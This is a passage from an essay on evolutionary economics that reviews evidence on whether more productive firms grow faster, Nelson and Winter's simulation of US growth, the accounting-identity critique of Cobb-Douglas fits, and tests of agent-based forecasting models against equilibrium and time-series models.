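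Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied the averaging method to 36,144 manufacturing firms between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry, movement of employment between firms contributed 10 percent of labour productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany. Nearly all the rest came from within firms. Selection was no stronger in the United States and Britain, which have a reputation for freer markets, and an industry with strong selection in one country often had weak selection in another. In textiles, for instance, movement between firms contributed 57 percent of the growth in France and a negative share in the other three countries.

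These figures leave out entry and exit, which the data could not identify. They also measure a firm's share by its number of employees, so a firm that becomes more efficient by cutting staff loses share even if it sells more than before.

### Whether fitter firms grow faster

A more direct test is whether more productive firms go on to sell more. In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) followed manufacturers with at least 20 employees, in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. They compared each firm with others in the same industry, such as machine tools or footwear. The more productive firms had clearly higher profit margins, but their sales grew at almost the same rate as those of less productive firms.

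They then allowed for lasting differences between firms that the data did not record. On average, productivity accounted for 12 percent of the variance in growth rates in Italy and 13 percent in France, and profitability accounted for 10 and 7 percent. (In the text they give much lower figures for productivity, mostly under 3 percent, but they seem to have scaled down a number that, by their own formula, is already a share of the total variance.) When they used averages over four or five years instead of annual figures, the share explained by productivity fell to about 4 percent in Italy and 3 percent in France.

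According to the evolutionary argument, more productive firms earn higher profits, and more profitable firms grow faster. In these data, efficient firms do earn more, but the second step fails because most of them do not use the money to expand much faster than their rivals. Under the replicator equation, a lasting productivity lead should also produce lasting growth. The same study found that a firm's productivity hardly changed from one year to the next, yet its growth rate in one year was a poor guide to its growth rate in the next.

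Dosi and colleagues found that the earlier method compared each firm mainly with its own past, so it missed any tendency for consistently more productive firms to grow consistently faster. With a method that includes this effect, productivity explained 19 percent of the variance in sales growth in France, 18 percent in Germany, 15 percent in the United States and 14 percent in Britain. However, almost all of this came from changes in productivity. The level of productivity, which determines growth in the replicator equation, explained close to nothing. A firm that had just become more productive tended to grow, while one that had been far ahead of its industry for years did not grow noticeably faster than the rest.

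Even the effect of productivity changes on growth may be overstated. If a factory receives an unexpectedly large order, its sales rise, and so does its output per worker, because the same staff are busier. Higher productivity then seems to have caused the growth, although the factory hasn't changed how it makes anything. Dosi and colleagues checked whether growth led to higher productivity in later years and found little sign of it, but that check cannot detect an effect within the same year.

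Studies of profit also give the theory little support. Alex Coad's *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* used data on 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Higher profits led to faster growth in sales and employment but slower growth in value added, and growth had a strong effect on profits. In a later study of French manufacturing, *Exploring the processes of firm growth* (2010), Coad found that firms tend to add staff first, then sell more, and then earn more. An increase in profits was generally not followed by much growth in sales or employment. In Nelson and Winter's models, by contrast, firms earn profits first and then use them to expand.

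Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, found much the same pattern among newly founded firms in the United States, which might be expected to face harsher selection because they have few reserves. These firms' growth followed changes in relative productivity, and profitability hardly mattered.

These results do not support optimizing theories. Dosi and colleagues point out that the main equilibrium models in which firms differ, including Ericson and Pakes's, also predict that the more efficient firms will grow faster.

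### Unused practices in Indian textile plants

If the growth of well-run firms does little to spread good practices, their spread depends on other firms adopting them, and some firms leave profitable practices unused for years. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues, showed this with a randomized experiment at 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 plants. They then spent another four months at 14 of the plants, helping managers introduce ordinary practices such as recording defects, servicing looms on schedule and keeping track of yarn stocks. The other six plants served as a comparison.

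The practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the help had opened more plants. Because the plants that received it were chosen at random, differences in talent or customers probably don't explain these results, although 20 plants is a small sample.

Some owners had never heard of these practices, and others doubted, without good reason, that they would be profitable. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which firms choose from a known list. It is weaker evidence for satisficing, since an owner who has never heard of a practice may still be dissatisfied with how the firm is doing.

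Competition had not forced the badly run firms out either. Owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family with senior posts, so even a well-run firm could grow only as far as family members had time to manage it. The number of men in the family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did. The better firms therefore could not grow enough to threaten the others, which is one reason for b to be small.

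Bloom and colleagues revisited the plants nine years later (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices but were still better managed than the comparison plants. They had often dropped practices after a plant manager left, which means those practices had not become routines. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms.

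### Whether selection is stronger than it looks

Defenders of market selection can reply that random errors in measuring productivity hide a real link between productivity and growth. If half of the measured variation in productivity were noise, the true share of growth explained would be twice the estimate, or 28 to 38 percent in the four countries that Dosi and colleagues studied. Most growth would still have other causes, and the level of productivity would still explain almost nothing, because its estimated share is near zero even when doubled.

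The errors may well be large. *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)* (Rotemberg and White, 2021) compared what American plants originally told the Census Bureau with the edited data that most researchers use. Productivity varied much more across plants in the original reports. Even with extreme values removed, a standard measure of how efficiently an industry divides its inputs among plants was about five times as high in the edited data as in the original data for 2002 and 2007, and about 50 times as high for 2012. The editing may have removed mistakes, real differences or both, so nobody can be sure how much productivity truly differs among plants.

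Prices cause a bias that is harder to dismiss. Most data record a firm's revenue, not the quantity it produces. Suppose Ames bakes twice as many loaves per worker as Burke and sells them for 30 percent less. Its revenue per worker is only 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times Burke's. A firm that cuts its price to win customers is the kind that should grow, but these data make it look less efficient than it is. A firm with no nearby competitors can charge more and look productive without being efficient. Syverson notes that measures based on physical quantities show even wider differences between producers.

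Dosi and colleagues suggest that the industry categories they used were also too broad. Fiat's small cars do not compete with Ferraris, so Ferrari's higher output per worker will not take customers from Fiat. Within each part of the market, a firm that becomes more productive may still gain on its direct rivals, which would explain why changes in productivity predict growth but levels do not. The idea is plausible, but Bottazzi and colleagues used narrower industries and still found a weak link between productivity and growth. Testing it properly would require data on individual products.

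Another reply is that selection works mainly through entry and exit, which the studies of surviving firms leave out. The evidence on entry and exit supports the theory better. Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have examined. The effect builds up over time. In the studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, American manufacturing plants that closed within a year had employed 2 percent of the workforce at its start, while those that closed within ten years had employed 28 percent. Plants that opened during the decade had 42 percent higher labour productivity at its end than the closed plants had at its start. Some of that difference reflects ten years of general progress, but studies over long periods still find a much larger role for entry and exit than annual studies do.

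The most striking case is American retailing in the 1990s. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, found that almost all growth in labour productivity there came from new shops replacing much less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains. A study that counts shops records these openings as entry, but each chain is a successful firm growing by copying its routines, which is what Nelson and Winter meant by market selection. Figures for plants or shops can therefore understate how much the fitter firms grow.

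Survival depends only loosely on how well a firm performs. Baily and colleagues (1992) noted that high-productivity plants close very often, even in successful and growing industries. In Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri's study of new American firms, the more productive firms were more likely to survive, but productivity and profitability explained little about which firms closed.

Selection among surviving firms may also be real but too slow to detect in studies covering less than a decade, but this would require lasting advantages. If a plant's lead makes it grow 2 percentage points faster than average this year, and the lead shrinks by 30 percent every year, its extra growth is 2 points, then 1.4, then 0.98. The total stays below 7 points no matter how many years pass. If leads last longer than this, the effect should be clearer in averages over several years, but Bottazzi and colleagues found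 that it was weaker.

The strength of selection may also change over time. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and two colleagues found that the link between productivity and employment growth has weakened among American businesses since the 1980s. Over the same period, changes in businesses' productivity became more varied, which by itself should have moved more workers between them. A value of b estimated for American industry in the 1980s would therefore overstate selection there today.

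## The simulation of United States productivity growth

Nelson and Winter wanted to use search and market selection to explain the growth of whole economies. The obvious result to explain was Solow's finding that extra capital accounted for only an eighth of the rise in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. Nelson, Winter and Schuette (1976), in *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model*, replaced Solow's production function with a computer model of competing firms and compared the results with his data. They promised only a "rough calibration" to the American figures. They thought that critics of mainstream theory had made little progress because they had offered nothing to replace it, and they took from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, the lesson that "you can't beat something with nothing". The model reappeared in the 1982 book.

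### How the simulated economy works

All the firms make the same good, which sells at a price of 1. Each firm has one technique, which consists of two fixed numbers: the labour and the capital that a unit of output requires. Spare workers cannot make up for a missing machine. The computer holds a finite pool of possible techniques, but a firm knows only the one it uses. Firms always produce as much as their capital allows and sell all of it. If n is labour per unit of output, k is capital per unit of output and w is the wage, then

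profit rate = (1 − w × n) / k

According to Silverberg and Verspagen (1995), in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth*, a firm in the simulation keeps its technique if its profit rate is 16 percent or more. A firm below 16 percent searches, either by looking for something new or by imitating another firm, with a fixed probability of each.

A firm looking for something new is likeliest to find a technique similar to its own, because the chance of finding a technique falls with its distance. Felipe and McCombie (2010), in *On Accounting Identities, Simulation Experiments and Aggregate Production Functions*, explain that the distance is a weighted average of the proportional changes in capital and labour:

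distance = v × |ln(new k / old k)| + (1 − v) × |ln(new n / old n)|

If v is 0.75, a technique that uses a fifth less capital is three times as far away as one that uses a fifth less labour. Nelson and Winter could therefore make the search favour labour-saving techniques by raising v.

When a firm imitates, its chance of finding a technique is proportional to that technique's share of total output, so it is three times as likely to find one that accounts for 30 percent of output as one that accounts for 10 percent. However it finds a technique, the firm estimates the profit rate it would earn and switches if the estimate is higher than its current rate. The estimates contain errors, so some switches are mistakes.

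Firms pay a fixed fraction of their profits as dividends, replace worn-out capital and spend the rest on expansion. A firm that makes losses shrinks. Would-be firms with no capital also search for techniques. When one of them finds a technique with an expected return above 16 percent, it has a 25 percent chance of entering the market, with a randomly drawn amount of capital.

These firms affect one another through the wage. The supply of labour grows by 1.25 percent a year, and when firms' demand for labour grows faster, the wage rises and every firm's profit rate falls.

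Parts of the simulation are crude even by the theory's own standards. A firm that finds a better technique converts its whole capital stock at once and pays only the cost of searching, whereas Intel needed months to get a new plant to match an old one. The simulated firms also never learn to search better or to aim higher than 16 percent. Silverberg and Verspagen call them "completely unintelligent" and consider the 16 percent rule an oddly literal reading of satisficing.

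### Why rising wages lead to more capital

Two made-up techniques show how the model responds to wages. Technique A needs 1 unit of labour and 2 of capital for each unit of output, and technique B needs 0.8 units of labour and 2.5 of capital.

| Wage | Profit rate with A | Profit rate with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 27.2% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 17.6% |

When the wage is 0.4, a firm using A has no reason to change. B becomes the better technique once the wage passes about 0.56. At 0.6, however, a firm using A still earns 20 percent, which is good enough that it doesn't search for a better technique. It starts to search only when the wage passes 0.68. If it then finds B, it switches without having compared all the available techniques to pick the best, and its capital per worker rises from 2 to about 3.1.

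Market selection works in the same direction. Suppose firms pay out a fifth of their profits and 5 percent of their capital wears out each year. At a wage of 0.7, a firm using A grows by 7 percent a year and a firm using B by 9.1 percent.

Rising wages also push firms back into searching. If every firm used A and found nothing better, employment would have to grow as fast as capital. Firms would bid up the wage until capital grew no faster than the labour supply, which on these figures happens at a profit rate of 7.8 percent. Every firm would start searching well before then, when its profit rate fell below 16 percent.

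The textbook firm also uses more machines when wages rise. Nelson and Winter admitted that their explanation "has a neoclassical ring", but pointed out that it doesn't rely on neoclassical premises, since some firms always lag behind and better techniques always remain undiscovered. Both theories predict the same direction of change, but its timing might distinguish them. Between wages of 0.56 and 0.68, a maximizer that knew of B and could switch freely would already have switched, while Nelson and Winter's firm would not have started looking.

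### The runs and the American record

Nelson and Winter derived the pool of techniques from Solow's figures for the private non-farm economy. They then varied four settings: how local the search was, how often firms imitated, how much they paid in dividends, and how strongly the search favoured saving labour. Each setting had a high and a low value, giving 16 combinations, and they reported 16 runs. Each setting was high in eight runs and low in the other eight, so they could estimate its effect by regression.

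Each run produced a history of output, capital, employment and wages that could be compared with the real one. Nelson and Winter asked only whether the simulated series resembled the actual ones in broad outline, and concluded that they did. Felipe and McCombie also describe the two sets of data as very similar. The similarity can hold only for long-run trends, because simulated firms always sell everything they can make, so the model cannot reproduce the idle factories of the 1930s.

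In runs where firms could more easily reach techniques unlike their own, technical change was faster, capital per worker was higher and output was less concentrated in a few firms. More imitation also raised capital per worker and reduced concentration. A stronger bias towards saving labour raised capital per worker. Higher dividends reduced capital per worker and slowed technical change, probably because firms with less to reinvest hire fewer people, so wages rise more slowly and fewer firms are pushed into searching for better techniques.

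The effect of dividends matters for Solow's calculation, which took as given the growth of A, the part that capital did not explain. In the simulated economy, investment raises wages, and higher wages lead firms to search for better techniques. Subtracting capital's direct contribution therefore does not show how much growth would have happened without the investment. For this reason, Nelson and Winter objected to the "clean distinction" between moving along a production function and shifting to a new one. Their model differs from Solow's in this respect, but some later neoclassical growth models also tie technical progress to investment or production, through learning by doing.

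### A good fit without a production function

Economists often give the production function a particular form, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted to American data in 1928:

Q = A × K^s × L^(1−s)

In the Cobb-Douglas production function, a 1 percent rise in capital raises output by s percent. In the textbook equilibrium, s also equals capital's share of income. Cobb and Douglas's estimates, 0.25 for capital and 0.75 for labour, were close to the actual income shares. After finding similar results across industries, Douglas concluded that the textbook theory of wages and profits was right.

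Nelson and Winter fitted such functions to the output of their own model. The R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in the data an equation accounts for, was often above 0.99. The estimate of s was also often close to capital's share, with one or two exceptions. Every firm in the model used fixed proportions and knew a single technique, but an economist who saw only the totals would have inferred that firms substituted capital for labour along a smooth curve and paid each input what it added at the margin. Nelson and Winter wrote that the absence of a production function was "clearly no barrier to a high degree of success" in using one to describe the data.

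This weakened the usual defence of aggregate production functions, which was that they give good empirical results. Economists had known since the 1940s that the production functions of different firms can be combined into one for the whole economy only under extremely restrictive conditions. *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow’s “Three Denials”* (Felipe and McCombie, 2024) quotes Solow's reply of 1966 that he saw the aggregate function as a parable or a tool for summarizing data, which economists should keep only "so long as it gives good empirical results". But such results are a poor reason to believe that an economy has a production function if an economy without one gives equally good results.

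### The accounting identity

Felipe and McCombie explain the good fit with arithmetic. By definition, the value of everything an economy produces goes either to workers or to the owners of capital:

output = w × L + r × K

where r is the profit rate. This is true whether firms optimize, satisfice or toss coins.

Suppose 100 workers earn 0.75 each and 250 units of capital earn 10 percent. Output is 75 + 25 = 100. The next year the wage rises by 2 percent, employment by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent, while the profit rate stays the same. Output is then 77.265 + 25.75 = 103.015. For comparison, take the Cobb-Douglas formula with s = 0.25, and let A grow in line with the wage raised to the power 0.75:

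100 × 1.03^0.25 × 1.01^0.75 × 1.02^0.75 = 103.015

The formula is correct to three decimal places, although the example includes no assumptions about how goods are produced. It fits because labour's share of income stayed at about 75 percent. The identity becomes a Cobb-Douglas function with a steadily growing A whenever the shares are roughly constant, the wage grows steadily and the profit rate has no trend. Felipe and McCombie report that real economies have usually come close to meeting all three conditions.

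A pricing rule can also keep the shares of labour and capital constant, whatever technology firms use. If every firm sets its price a third above its labour cost per unit, capital's share is always a quarter. The Carnegie School found that mark-up pricing was one of the standard procedures in companies, so this routine alone could produce the pattern that Douglas took for proof of the textbook theory.

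Some production functions do fit badly. Felipe and McCombie think this usually happens because wages and profit rates have not followed the smooth trend that the researcher assumed for A. The researcher can then improve the fit by allowing a curved trend or adjusting the capital figures for idle machines. How well a production function fits the data is therefore a poor test of whether it is correct.

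Other simulations support this explanation. In 1971 the economist Franklin Fisher ran 830 simulations of small economies over 20 years, each with two, four or eight firms. The firms had Cobb-Douglas functions with different exponents, and their capital could not validly be added up. To his surprise, the totals still fitted an aggregate Cobb-Douglas function, generally with an R-squared of around 0.99, and the function usually predicted wages well. Fisher concluded that the function works as long as labour's share happens to be steady, and that the steadiness need not come from the technology. His test of this was a little weak, because Cobb-Douglas firms tend to produce steady shares anyway. Nelson and Winter's firms use fixed proportions, so they do not have this built-in tendency.

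Herbert Simon, who supplied the idea of satisficing, helped to formalize this argument in 1963 and mentioned it in his Nobel lecture. Solow disputed parts of it, though Felipe and McCombie find his replies unconvincing. The identity removes the good fit as a reason to believe the theory, but a mainstream economist can fairly say that it does not rule out production functions. It does not refute Solow's estimate of technical change either. Applied to the example above, Solow's method gives growth in A of about 1.5 percent, which is 0.75 times the growth of the wage, and wages can hardly rise for forty years unless people find better ways of working.

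Data on physical quantities would be more informative. Felipe and McCombie ran simulations with Aashish Mehta in which estimates from physical quantities recovered the true effect of each input, while estimates from money values drifted towards the income shares. But economists can add loaves, cars and haircuts into a national total only by using their prices.

The arithmetic weakens the fit as evidence for Nelson and Winter's model just as much. Their simulated data fit a Cobb-Douglas function because income shares in the simulation were fairly steady, and many quite different models would produce data that fit too. Anwar Shaikh demonstrated this in 2005 with a growth model that has no search, imitation or competition between techniques. In his model, labour productivity rises by 2 percent a year, and wages depend on employment and labour's share. Once Shaikh had chosen a suitable time path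 for technical change, a Cobb-Douglas function also fitted these data very well.

The model could still help explain why the shares are steady. In it, labour's share of a firm's income is w × n. With technique A, this share rises from 60 to 70 percent as the wage rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and switching to B lowers it to 56 percent. Search can therefore keep the share from drifting upwards if the pool contains techniques that save labour about as fast as wages rise. But Nelson and Winter derived their pool from the American record, in which the shares had been fairly steady, so part of the result may come from the data rather than from search.

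### Criticisms and reconstructions

Windrum makes a similar complaint about the comparison with history. Output, capital, employment and wages are highly aggregated series that rise fairly smoothly, and conventional growth models reproduce them just as well. He adds that later evolutionary models produced similar results from very different assumptions about how firms learn, which suggests that matching such broad patterns is weak evidence about the process behind them. Silverberg and Verspagen object that Nelson and Winter compared their model only with neoclassical results and a single data set. The slowdown in productivity growth in the 1970s then cast doubt on some of the regularities that growth theorists were trying to explain.

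Windrum also criticizes the early evolutionary models for their small numbers of runs and lack of sensitivity analysis, which checks how far the results depend on particular settings and on luck. Nelson and Winter did 16 runs, more than some later modellers, who reported only one. But they ran each combination of settings only once, so their results do not show how much two runs with identical settings would differ by chance. They also did not vary the 16 percent threshold, so the runs do not show whether satisficing matters, or whether firms that searched all the time would have produced much the same history.

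Other researchers could have filled these gaps more easily with the full model. Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (1996), in *The Nelson and Winter Models Revisited*, complained that Nelson and Winter's simulations had "never been fully documented" and that the situation was confusing even for someone with all the research papers. They rebuilt several of the models as working programs, and Valente and Andersen, in *A hands-on approach to evolutionary simulation*, later moved these models to a system designed for simulations of this kind. Both reconstructions concentrated on the models of competition within an industry, which have their own chapters in the 1982 book, so they did less to test the account of American growth.

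Researchers who extended the models mostly changed the parts that looked least realistic. Murat Yildizoglu let some firms adjust their research spending in response to their own results and their rivals', while the rest spent a fixed share of profit, as in one of the competition models. The firms that learned tended to displace the others. Winter, Yuri Kaniovski and Giovanni Dosi simplified the framework enough to prove theorems about it, but they had to assume that only new entrants innovate. Silverberg, Verspagen and others tied new techniques to new machines, so that a firm has to invest before it can benefit from a discovery. These changes made the framework more believable, but none of these researchers repeated the comparison with Solow's data under different assumptions.

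The best defence of the original model is that it describes individual firms as well as the economy's totals. Solow's model has one production function for the whole economy and does not describe individual firms. The simulation produces a few large firms and many small ones, with different techniques and market shares that rise and fall, and it links these differences to firms' success in finding better methods. Windrum treats this as the second step of Nelson and Winter's procedure, in which a model should first reproduce the known totals and then help economists learn more about the process.

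That is an advantage over Solow, but a smaller one over dynamic equilibrium theory, in which firms also differ, grow and fail. Some of the variety is built into the model, since luck determines what firms find and how large entrants are. A stricter test would follow individual firms to see whether they search when profits fall below a threshold and expand when profitable, as the model assumes. The studies of French, Italian and American manufacturers have already tested the link from profit to expansion and found it weak.

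## Whether later simulation models forecast better than equilibrium models

Nelson and Winter compared their simulated economy with the same American data they had used to derive its techniques. Predicting data that played no part in building a model is a harder test. A formula with ten adjustable numbers can fit ten years of output figures exactly and still miss the eleventh by a wide margin. Economists therefore use out-of-sample forecasting, which means fitting a model to data up to some date, using it to predict what comes next, and measuring the error.

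### From the growth simulation to whole economies

Nelson and Winter's successors mostly built agent-based models, simulations in which many actors follow stated rules and their interaction produces the totals. In Silverberg and Verspagen's growth models, firms reinvest their profits, so the more profitable technologies take a growing share of the capital stock, much as in the replicator equation. Silverberg and Verspagen thought it reasonable to tie growth to profits, but the later French and Italian data gave this link little support. The firms in their models also search, and they copy the research spending of more successful rivals, so their search routine can also evolve.

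Giovanni Dosi, Giorgio Fagiolo and Andrea Roventini kept routines, search and selection in *Schumpeter Meeting Keynes* (2010). In their model, machine makers innovate and imitate. Consumer-goods firms buy the machines and follow routines, such as adding a mark-up to cost. Firms with lower prices gain market share under a version of the replicator equation. Unlike Nelson and Winter's firms, consumer-goods firms in this model can end up with unsold goods when spending falls, so the model produces slumps as well as growth.

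Economists have mainly judged such models by whether they reproduce broad regularities, called stylised facts, such as recurring booms and slumps or a few large firms alongside many small ones. Dawid, in *Agent-based Models of Innovation and Technological Change*, finds the results encouraging because nobody builds these patterns into the models and because equilibrium models explain several of them poorly. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, consider reproducing stylised facts a weak test because a model with enough adjustable settings can generate almost any pattern.

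The economist Barbara Bergmann made an early attempt to match a model to a particular economy. According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), her 1974 model fitted American statistics from 1967 to 1970, but when agent-based macroeconomics took off some thirty years later, its results were theoretical and had little connection to data.

### The Austrian test

Poledna and colleagues built an agent-based model intended to compete at forecasting. It simulates each of Austria's 8.8 million inhabitants and more than half a million businesses, using data from the census, national accounts, government statistics and input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Each quarter, firms predict growth and inflation, set prices and output, hire staff and borrow. Buyers then visit firms at random, with a higher chance of visiting those that are large or charge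 low prices.

The simplest competing model was an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own last value. For example, next quarter's growth might be 0.2 percent plus 0.4 times this quarter's. A vector autoregression predicts several series at once, each from the recent values of all of them, so its forecast of Austrian growth also uses exports, inflation, interest rates and growth in the euro area. Neither model contains any theory of how firms behave. The vector autoregression has 72 coefficients for its eight series, and the researchers had only 53 quarters of data to estimate them for the first forecasts. An error-correction model adds long-run relations, such as a tendency for exports and output to return to their usual ratio.

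The last competing model was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the standard equilibrium model that central banks use. Its households and firms optimize, and they expect the future to unfold as the model implies, apart from random shocks to things like productivity. Prices and wages adjust slowly. The firms in this version have the Cobb-Douglas production function that fitted Nelson and Winter's simulated data well.

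Poledna and colleagues started the forecasts from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019 and looked up to three years ahead. For the agent-based model, they averaged 500 simulations from each starting point. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Large misses count for more than in a plain average: misses of 1 and 3 percent give an error of about 2.2 percent rather than 2. The errors for the level of GDP, in percent, follow from the figures they report:

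| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Autoregression | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Equilibrium model | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Agent-based model | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Error-correction model | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Three years ahead, the agent-based model's error was about half that of the vector autoregression, but the simple autoregression did just as well. The error-correction model, which like the autoregressions has no firms, did best throughout. The agent-based model's GDP forecasts did not differ significantly from those of the vector autoregression at any horizon, but the test had little power at long horizons because ten years contain only three separate three-year periods.

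*Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, claimed that the model would "significantly outperform" its rivals in the long run. The published version says only that the model can compete with them.

The equilibrium model did clearly worse on interest rates. Its errors a year or more ahead were about three times those of the autoregression, while the agent-based model's errors were roughly the same as the autoregression's. One possible reason is that the equilibrium model did not include the limit on how far below zero a central bank can push rates, but a version designed to avoid this problem did no better.

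In another round, the researchers gave all the models the actual future values of exports and imports, and gave all but the equilibrium model those of government spending too. All the GDP forecasts improved. Three years ahead, the equilibrium model's GDP error was a third lower than that of an autoregression with the same information, and the agent-based model's was an eighth lower. But the equilibrium model's forecasts of household consumption became much worse, mainly because of how the researchers had to force it to match the trade values.

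The agent-based model also forecasts individual industries, with mixed success. It forecast construction somewhat better than a vector autoregression did, but its three-year error for real estate was nearly four times the autoregression's. Poledna and colleagues point out that real estate output depends heavily on how statisticians estimate rents, which the model does not describe.

No one could have made these forecasts at the time, because all the models used revised data and Austria's input-output tables appear four or five years late. The agent-based model also took many of its settings from annual figures for the year a forecast began, so a forecast from the first quarter used some information about the next three quarters. This could have given it a small advantage over models that used only quarterly series.

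### Central banks and later versions

In *CANVAS*, Hommes, He and colleagues (2025) adapted the Austrian model for the Bank of Canada, with one simulated person or firm for every hundred real ones. They report that *CANVAS* forecast GDP growth and consumption better than the bank's own equilibrium model and was competitive with a vector autoregression. They still write in their introduction that the Austrian model significantly outperformed its rivals in the long run, which the published tests do not support. The bank has used *CANVAS* for projections and exploring alternative scenarios, but it says in its summary of the model that its projections rely mainly on two other large models.

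*BeforeIT.jl* (2025) describes a software package from the Bank of Italy that makes the Austrian model easier for other researchers to run. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti applied a similar approach to Italy in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (2025).

The broadest comparison covers 38 countries. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) added a housing market and more varied households to the Austrian design. In 33 countries, their three-year forecasts of output, inflation, investment, household consumption and government consumption were all more accurate than those of both the Austrian model and an autoregression. This is stronger evidence than a tie in one country, but the comparison left out equilibrium models and the error-correction model that had done best in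 Austria.

A much smaller model in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) did worse. It has about 2,000 simulated workers and takes nearly all its data from a single input-output table. New firms appear where demand is unmet, and firms close when their wealth falls below zero. Once the simulated economy resembles the table, it runs freely for twelve months, and its growth is the forecast for the next year.

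For Austria from 2011 to 2019, the forecasts missed annual growth by an average of 1.22 percentage points, compared with 0.79 for the International Monetary Fund. Jaraiz emphasizes five "normal" years, when the average miss was only 0.42 points, and argues that no such model could have foreseen the euro crisis and its aftermath from 2012 to 2015. But the official forecasters had to predict those years too. Jaraiz also counts 2014 and 2015 as normal for Sweden but not for Austria, so the label involves some judgement. On the growth figures in Jaraiz's comparison with official forecasters, predicting 2 percent every year would have given an average miss of about 0.8 points.

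For Germany the forecasts were too high every year, by 3.7 points on average. Jaraiz attributes this to Germany's dependence on exports. However, the forecasts for France were also too high, by 2.8 points on average, and France trades less relative to its output than Austria does. In a trial on other countries, the model predicted growth of 10.1 percent for the Czech Republic in 2011, but actual growth was 1.8 percent. Jaraiz reports these failures and suggests simulating trading partners together.

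### The problem of free parameters

The economist Christopher Sims wrote in 1980 of the "wilderness of bounded rationality". Although there is only one way to optimize a given objective, there are countless ways to fall short, and each may add its own adjustable parameters to a model. A modeller who can choose freely among them may fit the data well with rules that nobody follows.

Poledna and colleagues responded by taking most of the model's numbers from records. For example, the share of profits that firms pay out comes from the national accounts, and the number of firms in each industry comes from business statistics. To limit the choice of how expectations are formed, they have everyone in the model forecast growth and inflation with an autoregression, re-estimated each quarter. They still guess some numbers, such as the number of foreign customers, which they set at half the number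 of Austrian firms. The data also don't determine which rules to put in the model.

Wiese and colleagues instead estimate the numbers that nobody can observe. They choose a range of possible values for each, run the model many times with values from those ranges, and train a neural network to recognize which values tend to produce which results. They then use the network to estimate which values are plausible given the real data, and how certain the estimates are. One of these numbers measures how much a shortage of staff limits a firm's production plans, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The estimate for Austria was 0.53, compared with 0.03 for shortages of materials.

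This makes it harder to pick convenient values, but it only finds the best values for a given set of rules, and the rules may still be wrong. Out-of-sample tests help detect wrong rules, though less when modellers already know what happened. All the forecast errors above are for years that had passed before the researchers published their comparisons. A modeller who tries several designs and keeps the one that forecasts best has in effect fitted the model to the test data. Publishing forecasts before the outcomes are known would prevent this. Modellers could also report how much the forecasts change when they alter the rules, but Windrum noted in 2004 that modellers had no agreed standard for such checks.

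### How much credit belongs to the evolutionary theory

The Austrian model contains very little of Nelson and Winter's theory. It comes from a different family of agent-based models, and its firms do not search for better techniques. All firms in an industry need the same fixed amounts of labour, capital and materials per unit of output. Customers favour cheaper sellers, but this cannot spread a better technique because no firm has one. When a firm goes bankrupt, a new one replaces it. The Canadian version also keeps technology fixed, and Hommes and colleagues leave technical progress to later research.

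These models, like Nelson and Winter's, assume that firms follow simple rules. A model of the Austrian economy with rule-following firms forecast GDP about as well as one with optimizing firms that have consistent expectations. Forecasting GDP therefore does not seem to require assuming that firms optimize. But an autoregression forecast GDP equally well without modeling firms at all, so the result is weak evidence about how firms decide.

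The tie with the autoregression makes sense because the simulated firms forecast with autoregressions themselves. If they expect the economy to grow by half a percent, they plan to produce half a percent more. Output then grows by about that much unless they run short of workers, materials, credit or customers. Poledna and colleagues say the model stays close to such self-fulfilling paths.

Differences between firms, which are central to evolutionary theory, also contributed less than one might expect. Wiese and colleagues included switches that let each firm adjust its growth forecast and prices to its own sales and costs. Their procedure turned these switches off in all 38 countries. The simulated firms still differed in size and finances, but the model's forecasts were best when firms relied on shared predictions for their industry and for prices.

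Jaraiz's model has more selection and explicitly follows Nelson and Winter, but its technology is also fixed. Bankruptcy and entry determine how many firms each industry has, not which methods spread. Its errors are therefore weak evidence against the theory, just as the Austrian results are weak evidence for it. In the models of Dosi, Fagiolo and Roventini, firms do search and compete with different techniques, but Wiese and colleagues' survey describes these models as reproducing stylised facts, not forecasting.

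Forecasts over three years may be the wrong test for a theory of search and selection. If productivity rises by about 1 percent a year, a trend line predicts it as well as a detailed account of where the improvement comes from. A more informative test would be to compare forecasts over ten years or more from the same model with and without search and selection. The test should also include predictions of which firms grow and which techniques spread, since an autoregression of GDP cannot make them.

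## Models of the computer and pharmaceutical industries

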